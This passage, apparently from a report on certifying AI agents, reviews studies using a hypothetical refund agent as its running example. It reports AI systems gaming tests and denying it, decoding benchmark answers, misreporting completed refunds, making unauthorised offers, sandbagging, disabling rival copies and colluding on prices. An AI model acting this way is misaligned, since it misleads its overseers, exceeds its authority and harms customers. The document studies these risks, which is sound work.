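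These figures don't show how often an agent would cheat when handling refunds, because the rate depends heavily on the task. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. By contrast, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one test. A certifier would have to measure cheating on work similar to what the agent will do. These rates are also a poor guide to how often agents cheat in groups, since Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that agents copy cheating from one another.

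Cheating can greatly inflate a test score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) studied 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that more than a third of their apparent successes involved cheating. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating but didn't stop it.

Asking the agent afterwards is not a dependable check either. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI used a language model to search the full records of the models' reasoning and actions, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases. The retailer would therefore want a certifier to examine what the agent did in at least some of the trials, including those that appeared to go well.

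### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. According to MIRI, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found and decoded the answers online. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists such awareness among the main limitations of testing a model shortly before its release. If an agent is more careful in tests than in real use, its measured failure rate will be too low, and running 30,000 trials instead of 299 won't correct this.

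A model may also do less than it could without saying so, for example by blaming an obstacle that doesn't exist. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception". A tester who takes such a result at face value will underestimate the model. For refunds, this is probably less of a problem than an agent that is careful only in tests, because a company won't deploy an agent that does poor work in a trial.

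The retailer's best protection is to keep testing the agent on real work. Each month, clerks could check 299 decisions drawn at random from the 10,000 the agent has just made. They would find about 3 errors by a good agent and 24 by a bad one. The sample would reflect the current mix of requests and the current model version, and the agent would have no obvious way to detect which decisions the clerks will check. Checking the sample would take about 3% of the work the clerks did before.

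## Tests of teams: agents among colleagues, people and other agents

The refund agent will work as part of a team. It relies on notes from the fraud program, hands some cases to the clerks, and may share a case log with other copies of itself. Even if the retailer had an ability profile and a failure rate for every member, it could not work out from them how well the team would do.

Suppose the agent decides 1% of requests wrongly when its information is correct, and the fraud program writes false notes about 4% of customers. If the agent checks every note and ignores the false ones, the team's failure rate stays at about 1% and the retailer earns 2.96 euros per decision. If the agent accepts every note, the failure rate rises to nearly 5% and the retailer loses 1.16 euros per decision, even though the agent and the program have the same individual scores in both cases.

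### A working day in a simulated company

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave among colleagues. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent spends one working day in a simulated organisation, in one of 60 occupations. The agent starts with a job title, an email account and a folder of company documents, and receives work by email and chat. Language models play the colleagues, 482 in total, each with a role, some authority and goals that may conflict with the agent's work.

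These colleagues act only when something the agent does reaches them or when a script triggers them, and the testers throw out any run in which the scripted events did not happen as written. Each of the agent's turns counts as 30 simulated seconds, so a slow model is no more likely to miss a deadline than a fast one. When the simulated day ends, a language model grades the run against written checks, of which there are 566 across all the tasks. Each check covers one thing the agent had to do or avoid, and the agent passes the day only if it passes all of that day's checks.

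Some checks are technical, meaning the agent can pass them alone with the material it has, while others are organisational, because the right action depends on other people. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an employee who must determine staff service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but a handbook, the merger agreement and an outside consultant each hold part of the answer, they may contradict one another, and some of the information is confidential. Only 118 of the 522 prominent benchmarks in the paper's survey, or 23%, are presented as covering any difficulty of this kind.

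On average, the eleven models in CoworkerBench passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. They did worst on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence, where they passed 61.3%. On tasks with both kinds of check, the three strongest set-ups failed 305 runs. They passed every technical check in 79.0% of these, so a tester who looked only at the technical work would have approved about 240 failed runs.

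In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station and has to rearrange the schedule because a network broadcast displaces a local show. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model in the study, updated the listings and informed everyone who needed to know. In two of its three runs, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those runs, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

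Some of the other failures could easily happen at the retailer. Agents issued refunds after a superficial look at the record, or said that a refund had gone through when it hadn't. They also hinted at a secret while declining to reveal it. A refund agent would do this if it told a suspected fraudster that it couldn't comment on security reviews.

GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of the days on a single run and passed all three runs on 50.0% of the tasks. An ordinary office would probably see fewer failures, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development.

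### Progress on work, discretion and restraint

Models are improving quickly at these tasks. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, passed only 20.3% of the days on a single run. But the improvement is uneven. The rate of work left undone fell by a factor of 5.4 between the three weakest and the three strongest set-ups. Overstepping, such as making someone else's decision, fell by a factor of 2.4, and leaks of private information fell by a factor of 1.7. Letting a model reason for longer cut failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%.

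Barres and colleagues also compared the results with an index of general capability. A model's position on the index correlated strongly with its results on most checks (0.87) but only weakly with whether it kept confidences (0.30). The second figure is much less certain, because it rests on 36 checks, and human reviewers and the automated judge disagreed more often about these than about the rest. When the researchers left out the four models they had used to select tasks and the newer versions of two of them, the difference between the correlations was no longer statistically significant. Still, a certifier would be unwise to assume that an agent with a strong ability profile will also keep confidences.

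### Professionals in the same jobs

The researchers also had 54 American professionals in business and finance work through some of the same days. An AI assistant helped them on 126 of their 186 days. The table compares people and agents on the checks that both groups faced.

| Kind of check | Passed by people | Passed by the average agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% |
| Organisational, apart from discretion and fairness | 53% | 74% |
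| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% |

Barres and colleagues state that the comparison favours the agents. The professionals had to find their way around an unfamiliar company while the clock ran at eight times normal speed, but an agent could read any amount of material in a single 30-second turn. The professionals' assistant also couldn't open spreadsheets or documents. The table is therefore poor evidence that agents do office work better than people.

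The agents' lead nearly vanishes in the last row, but with such a short time limit, this is doubtful evidence that discretion is their weak point. People who run out of time leave work unfinished and fail technical checks, but they can't leak anything in an email they never wrote. The time limit may therefore have lowered people's technical scores more than their scores for discretion.

The participants' estimates of their own scores were unrelated to their actual scores and were 27 percentage points too high on average. A retailer that asks its clerks how well they work with the agent should therefore not expect a reliable answer.

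### What the grader needs

Reading a full day of emails is slow, so a certifier would want to automate the grading. Barres and colleagues had five of the models grade 446 runs on whether the agent had handled the day well, without showing them the checks. Four of the five flagged only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. All five approved both of the television days with the unauthorised offer, on every reading. Three of the five also graded their own runs markedly more leniently.

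Automated grading worked much better with the written checks. The judge agreed with the human reviewers' final view on 97.8% of the checks they examined. A certifier can therefore leave much of the reading to a model, but people first have to write down what the agent may decide, promise and share. Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, supplies human experts to AI developers, so it has some financial interest in this conclusion.

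Those rules will differ between firms. Quality reviewers rated most of the checks fair, but some of the professionals found the simulated companies' rules about hierarchy stricter than those at their own workplaces. For example, a clerk's email offering a 10-euro voucher would be good service at a retailer that lets any clerk offer one, but a breach at a retailer that requires a manager's approval.

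### Shortcuts that spread through a team

An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may do so constantly once it sees others succeed by cheating. Vaid tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six models. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions told them not to trick the tests and to stop and report if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that simply produced the answer the faulty test expected.

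Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, each marked as accepted or not. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% cheated because of one extra sentence in the team's instructions, which told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained a cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

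These figures show that an individual score can be badly misleading. Suppose 16 agents share a record, and each has a 7% chance of cheating on its own. If they act independently, there is a 69% chance that at least one cheats in the first round. If the system accepts that cheat, almost every agent that opens the record afterwards may copy it.

Catching a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one cheat in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

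Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it began cheating to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share rose to only 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

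The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. Restarting agents between cases may therefore be an easy precaution.

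This is strong evidence about one model in one situation. About 16,000 of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments, and an honest agent could never pass the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

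The case log is the retailer's equivalent of the shared record. If one copy of the agent closes a case without checking the courier's record and the system marks it "resolved", the other copies may follow that example. A certifier could plant such a case in the log and count how many agents start skipping the check.

### When a person reviews the AI's decisions

Many firms would add a human reviewer to catch the agent's errors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare different tasks, they measured differences in units of the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of the results:

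$$g \approx \frac{\text{average result of the pair} - \text{average result of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Overall, pairs of a person and an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When the person was better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

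One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks, and two of their results show the pattern. People recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

A little algebra suggests why a strong AI is hard to improve on. Let a be the share of decisions that the AI gets right. The reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong decisions and spoils a share w of its right ones:

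$$\text{accuracy of the pair} = a(1-w) + (1-a)c$$

Suppose the reviewer catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the pair does better than the AI alone as long as the reviewer overturns less than about 18% of its correct decisions. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.5%. With an agent that accurate, a retailer's clerk who overturned one in a hundred of its correct refund decisions would make the results worse than the agent's alone.

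The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The latest run covers 420 papers and has similar results. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The human checks on the automated pipeline were also small.

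Dividing the work seems more promising than having a person check all of it. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and experiments with divided work may also differ in other ways. Still, the finding gives some support to the plan to let the agent decide routine refunds alone and send clerks the cases it is likely to get wrong.

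Individual experiments from 2026 differ too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 420 participants that tested several ways of combining people with a strong model. The best reached 69.3% accuracy, just 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers helped them when the AI was right but not when it was wrong, so they improved little in the cases where their help was most needed.

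By contrast, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found a clear gain in deciding how much stock to order. A standard mathematical method recommended an amount, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. This combination scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, which gave the method's recommendation only to a person or only to the model. The result is encouraging for retailers, but the gain is an average over only three ordering problems.

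### Is working with AI a separate skill?

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, measured people's ability to work with AI separately from their ability to work alone. They used data on 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Their statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and both abilities for each person.

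The researchers estimate that the two abilities have a correlation of 0.64, with a plausible range of 0.48 to 0.79. Even at the top of that range, about 38% of the variation in one ability cannot be predicted from the other (1 minus the square of the correlation, or 1 − 0.79²). The retailer's best refund clerk will therefore often, but not always, be the best person to work with the agent.

People who were better at working out what the AI knew got more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. Riedl and Weidmann inferred this skill from how people wrote their requests to the AI. A clerk with this skill might realise that the agent hasn't seen the courier's latest notice and tell the agent what it says.

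Unlike in the average experiment in the meta-analyses, people working with GPT-4o in this one did better than either people or GPT-4o alone. The form of the exchange may explain part of the difference. In a second set of data, people received the AI's advice with an explanation but couldn't reply, and on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without the advice. A clerk who can only press "approve" or "reject" is in much the same position.

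The models in the study, GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B, are old, and newer ones may need less guidance. Each person gave only about 16 answers, and the researchers say their result describes the population, not any individual's rank. The result supports training and selecting clerks for this work, but an examiner could not yet use it to certify a particular clerk.

### When several agents beat one

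A vendor may offer the retailer a team of specialised agents instead of one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving each the same tools and the same total computing. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and a program merged their answers. "Centralised" teams had a coordinating agent, "decentralised" teams discussed the task among themselves, and "hybrid" teams combined the two arrangements. The table shows the change in success rate relative to a single agent.

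| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in a game | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis can be split up, with one agent reading company filings while another searches the news. The planning task, making objects in the game *Minecraft*, has steps that must happen in order. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and finish in three turns. The teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. They used up their computing on messages.

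Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. A usable refund agent succeeds far more often than that, and most of its steps depend on the previous one. This suggests the retailer should prefer one agent unless a vendor can show its team does better on refunds. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and some tests used as few as 20 tasks.

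Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra computing that poor coordination caused. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. A central check seems to help, but a vendor could not use the amplification figures to claim that it makes a team four times as accurate.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) likewise describes teams as beneficial only under some conditions. It compares these teams to networks of computers, which also lose time to communication and can end up with conflicting versions of the same data.

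### Listening to the member who is right

A team can fail even when one of its members has the right answer. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. They measured how far a team fell short of its best member:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{score of the best member} - \text{score of the team}}{\text{score of the best member}}$$

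If the best member is right 80% of the time and the team 60%, the gap is 25%. On five sets of difficult questions, the gaps ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%. Even telling the teams which member was the expert did not close the gaps. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and the others', and larger teams did worse. Because the agents compromised, a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

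Seven months later, some of the same researchers showed that better organisation could reverse the result. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) let a team of three models practise on 15 mathematics problems. One member studied the team's past conversations and proposed new roles and rules for discussion, and the researchers kept those that worked. On new problems in mathematics and physics, the team was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% for its best member. Choosing a right answer whenever any member had one would have scored only 59.0%, so the team must have solved some problems that no member could solve alone.

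In one case, all three models first gave wrong answers. One had the central idea but miscounted, another corrected the count, and the third checked the reasoning.

The gains were largest where the team could tell right reasoning from wrong. A second team, working on science and logic questions, produced a right answer during discussion 87.9% of the time but chose it only 72.8% of the time. A team of refund agents might therefore help with questions about the returns policy, where a member can point to the relevant clause. It would probably help less with a blurred photograph, where nobody can show who is right.

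### Identical agents, hidden facts and rival goals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes failures that testing one agent alone would not reveal. One cause is that copies of a model tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an experiment with a limited job queue, agents that had no other way to coordinate flooded the system with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million jobs, of which the system accepted 117.

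In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also held some information of its own. For most models, the majority chose correctly in 17% to 36% of groups, which is worse than chance. With Claude Mythos 5, the majority was right in about 85% of groups. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If one of the retailer's agents reads the courier's record and another examines the photograph, they may make a decision that neither would make if it had seen both.

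Agents can also conflict because different people gave them incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. Some disabled the accounts of other copies or wrote programs that repeatedly shut down those copies' work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Yet copies of the stronger models often locked other copies out before making peace.

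The retailer could create a milder version of this conflict by telling the refund agent to satisfy customers quickly and the fraud agent to reduce payments. Agents can also cooperate in harmful ways. When Anthropic had agents set prices for competing sellers, those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices within three rounds, and even those without one matched each other's prices. A customer or a competition authority would want a certificate to cover this behavior, although a retailer might not.

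These experiments cover only Anthropic's models in artificial situations, and they show what can happen but not how often. Their most useful lesson for a certifier is that agents' ability does not always match how well they coordinate.

### Designing the organisation around its agents

Human organisations have long dealt with members who make mistakes, have incomplete information or disagree. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) propose adapting organisation theory to the weaknesses of language models, since rules that work for people may not work for agents. For example, an agent may drift out of its assigned role over a long conversation, and a faulty component can mislead a whole group.

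They call an organisational principle constructive if it improves average performance over a set of tasks compared with a baseline:

$$\text{average of } R(S;H) > \text{average of } R(S;H_0)$$

S is the system of agents, H is the new principle, H₀ is the old one, and R is the measure of performance. For the retailer, R could be the gain per decision, and H might be a rule that the refund agent must see the courier's record rather than a summary. The retailer could run the same requests with and without the rule and keep whichever version earned more.

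The proposal covers design, growth and management. One design question is how much a single agent should be able to do. An agent that chooses among all the available tools has to be very capable, and it can do more harm if it misbehaves. A firm can instead give each tool to a specialised agent, which limits what each agent can do but creates more chances for misunderstanding. A second question is how to divide the work. A medical system could have one agent for each speciality, which makes it easier to bring in the right expert, or one for each step of the diagnosis, which makes errors easier to trace.

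Xian and colleagues call their principles preliminary and don't test them in experiments. The studies of teams provide some experimental evidence, which suggests keeping work that must happen in order with one agent, giving decisive evidence to whoever makes the decision, and keeping unchecked shortcuts out of shared records. It also suggests not modeling agent teams on human committees, since human teams usually follow a known expert and the agents in Pappu and El's experiments did not.

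### What a team certificate would have to fix

A certificate for a team would have to list every member, including the version of each model and the fraud program, so each combination would need its own tests. A vendor that offers five models and supports three fraud programs and two levels of permission is selling 30 different teams. Showing that each fails less than 1% of the time would take at least 8,970 trials in total.

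The certificate would also have to specify who may make which decisions. The television agent's unauthorised offer was a failure only because the decision was the sales manager's to make. For the refund team, the rules might be that the agent may pay up to 50 euros, only a clerk may accuse a customer of fraud, and no one may promise a delivery date without the courier's confirmation.

Permissions are the technical limits that enforce such roles. If the email system holds every message containing an offer until a manager releases it, the agent can't repeat the television mistake, however poor its judgement. But the manager has more messages to read, and may start releasing them unread. A test with the block in place is weak evidence of how the agent would behave without it, so a retailer that later removed the block to save time would no longer have the certified team.

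A team's certificate, like a single agent's, should also name the tasks it covers. If a refund team took on negotiating with couriers, for example, it would have more secrets to keep and more promises to make.

If a shortcut can spread through a shared case log, 299 successful cases from that log are not independent trials, and they may be weak evidence of how another team would develop. The certifier would have to start many separate teams with empty logs, let each run for some time, and repeat part of the test with a planted shortcut.

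### What simulated offices leave out

Barres et al. acknowledge that CoworkerBench's simulated colleagues may be more patient or cooperative than real ones. The human participants found them more terse and formal than their own coworkers. Changing the model that played the colleagues made no significant difference to the agents' scores, which shows that the results don't depend on one model's style, but the models may all behave differently from people.

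Each simulation also lasts a single day in a small company, and the colleagues can't talk to one another without the agent unless the script allows it. The simulations therefore miss slower changes, such as a customer learning over several months which story gets a refund, or a clerk gradually ceasing to read the cases that the agent passes on. The field experiment with AI refund offers, however, found signs of strategic behaviour among real customers.

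The retailer can test some of this on its own team. Over several months, it could slip false fraud notes about invented customers into the clerks' ordinary work without telling them which notes are planted. If the team catches 59 out of 59, the retailer can be 95% confident that the team misses fewer than 5% of such notes. That would hold only for notes as easy to spot as the planted ones, so the retailer should copy the planted notes from real mistakes the fraud program has made.

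## Experiments and surveys with the people who delegate

Before the retailer buys the refund agent, a manager will probably type in ten or twenty requests, read the decisions and form an opinion of what the agent can do. If people judge AI systems well this way, they have little need for outside measurement. If they judge badly, a certificate helps only if it leads them to rely on the right agents, and not just to think better of any agent that has one.

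### Guessing the rest from one answer

The manager has to guess from a few answers how the agent would handle everything else. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses from paid online participants. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, business and logic puzzles.

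For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. When they did, their revisions were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict them fairly well (an AUROC of 0.81). BERT's predictions suggest that people are more likely to change their minds after seeing a wrong answer (a 46% chance) than after seeing a right one (32%).

Language models don't fail where people expect. Participants who saw a model correctly answer a question about what the philosopher Hume thought morality was based on became more confident that it could identify which of two stories described a clear wrong. Meta's Llama-2 answered the Hume question correctly but failed to identify stabbing someone as worse than taking away a child's games.

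This can make a more able model worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who finds that the first model can't do calculus will give it only arithmetic and will get no errors. The same user might trust the second model with all mathematics. If the three kinds of problem are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong.

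To measure the cost of such misjudgements, the researchers score each belief as

$$\text{score} = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will answer correctly. α is how many times worse it is to rely on a wrong answer than to miss a right one. Someone with these preferences should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). The retailer saves 4 euros on a right decision and loses 100 on a wrong one, so its α is 25 and its threshold is about 96%.

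This step used BERT's predictions in place of real people's beliefs. GPT-4 scored highest of eight models (0.569) with a threshold of 50%, but lowest (0.379) with a threshold of 99%, where the much smaller Alpaca scored highest (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. At a threshold of 99%, nearly the whole score depends on how sceptical people are about the questions the model gets wrong. The scores imply that people gave every model a slightly better than 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and that the models differed by only a percentage point or two. The researchers also divide each score by the highest score that perfect judgement could achieve, so a model gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. A retailer might well be better off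 with GPT-4 even though it ranked last.

People expected every model to succeed on most of the questions it would get wrong, and this finding seems more robust. But they had seen only one answer, and a manager who tries twenty requests should predict better. The models date from 2023, and people have had a lot of practice with AI since then.

The retailer could test its own staff's judgement with a small experiment. Before seeing the agent's decisions, the clerks would look at 300 requests and pick the 60 they think it is most likely to get wrong. The bad agent would make about 24 errors across the 300, and random picking would catch about five of them. If the clerks catch fifteen, their judgement is useful for dividing up the work, but if they catch six, the retailer needs a better predictor.

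### Trust and correct reliance

Many studies survey people about how much they trust an AI system. Their answers are easy to collect but are weak evidence of how well they use it. A person relies on a system correctly when they follow its right advice and reject its wrong advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

Suppose a badge on the refund agent leads the clerks to accept another 100 of its decisions unread. The retailer gains 296 euros if it is the good agent, which fails 1% of the time, and loses 432 euros if it is the bad agent, which fails 8% of the time. A questionnaire would measure the same rise in trust in both cases.

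*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) measured trust and behaviour. In one experiment, 126 people received advice from an AI whose stated confidence was too low, about right or too high.

| AI's stated confidence | Trust in its accuracy (average rating) | Advice adopted | Misuse (following wrong advice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 4.42 | 45% | 32% |
| About right | 5.01 | 59% | 29% |
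| Too high | 4.42 | 46% | 32% |

People trusted the AI less and took less of its advice when it was overconfident or underconfident. The AI's calibration explained about 9% of the variation in how much advice they took. But the differences in how much bad advice they followed were no larger than chance would produce, so their distrust did not protect them. Much of the advice they rejected must have been right.

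A certifier could therefore help by checking an agent's calibration, because people seem to make more use of an agent whose confidence is accurate. But the experiment gives no reason to think that accurate confidence also helps people catch the agent's mistakes.

### What people ask a machine to do

The manager also has to give the agent instructions, and how she gives them may affect her own honesty. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) report 13 experiments on this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first, 597 people took a standard cheating test in which they rolled a die ten times in private and earned 1 cent for reporting a 1, 2 cents for a 2, and so on up to 6 cents.

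Some people reported the rolls themselves, and 95% of them were honest. The others had to let a machine report for them, and the researchers randomly assigned them one of three ways to instruct it. When people wrote down which number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, about half were honest. When they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest.

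In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern. The pattern also held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

Köbis and colleagues explain that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. Few managers would write "refuse valid claims from customers who are unlikely to complain". It is much easier to write "keep refunds below 2% of sales", which an agent might do by refusing those same claims.

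People who wrote instructions in ordinary language were more honest than those who used the dial. About a quarter of their instructions asked for cheating, and in the die-roll task they asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. In a second task, people earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

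The agents themselves differed much more. When told to cheat outright, human agents complied in only roughly 25% to 40% of cases, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied in about 95% of cases in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. A general reminder about fairness reduced the models' compliance somewhat. An explicit ban on the specific lie, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best but usually did not stop the cheating completely.

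The four models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny. How much people cheat with a dial probably depends less on the model than refusals do. A certifier could check directly whether the retailer's managers have to write explicit rules or can just set a target, and could test how the agent responds to a dishonest order.

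In a supplementary experiment, people could choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports, and they preferred dishonest agents. They were also more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This is a problem for the market argument, because Akerlof's buyers want the better car, while some buyers of agents may want one that cheats for them. A certificate that only published an agent's record of honesty could help them find one. To protect the retailer's customers, the certificate would need a minimum standard, and someone other than the retailer would have to require it.

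### Do labels raise trust?

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each respondent chose one high-stakes AI system, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes system, such as route planning, and rated both from 0 to 100. Respondents then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate for digital services, and rated the same systems again, assuming each system had earned it.

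| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The increases are between 0.27 and 0.51 standard deviations, which is small to medium. They probably overestimate what a label would do in a shop. The same people gave both ratings within 15 minutes, after questions about the label, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. No group rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Nobody used an AI system either, so the survey can't show whether the extra trust would go to systems that deserve it.

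Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed worried that a label without a measure of accuracy could lead to "blind trust". One wanted the label to show whether the AI had been right 99% of the time or only 80%. The label has 35 criteria, grouped under security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. "Reliability" here includes things like keeping the service running, but a refund agent could be available day and night and still refuse valid claims. Only 2 of the 12 thought that "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected from the name.

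*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted verification, although seals for verification were the ones they understood least. One possible explanation, which *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) recounts, is that labels work best on systems that people already find moderately trustworthy and do little for those they trust very much or very little. This partly fits the Swiss survey, where the label had less effect on the low-stakes systems, which people already trusted more.

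A newer experiment used labels with several levels. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label in green, yellow or red, depending on how well they supposedly met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Pfeuffer paired labels and products at random so that the look of a product could not explain the results.

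Trust, acceptance and the intention to use a product all rose with the level on the label, and people said they would pay more for a higher level. Advertising slogans made no difference. People who knew more about AI reacted more strongly to the labels, trusting products with green labels more and those with red labels less.

Pfeuffer deliberately did not tell participants what a product had to do to earn a green light, and there were no actual thresholds. Participants trusted a colour, and the better informed did so most readily. A label from a careless certifier might have worked just as well, at least until people used the product.

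Pfeuffer's participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one. Buyers in Lizzeri's model are more suspicious of uncertified products. If retailers judge untested products as leniently as Pfeuffer's participants did, bad vendors would do better to avoid testing, and middling vendors would gain nothing from it. Only the best vendors would apply, and buyers would go on overrating the worst ones. Professional buyers may be more suspicious than participants rating pictures of fridges, but the designers of a voluntary scheme shouldn't rely on that.

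### When a certified system makes mistakes

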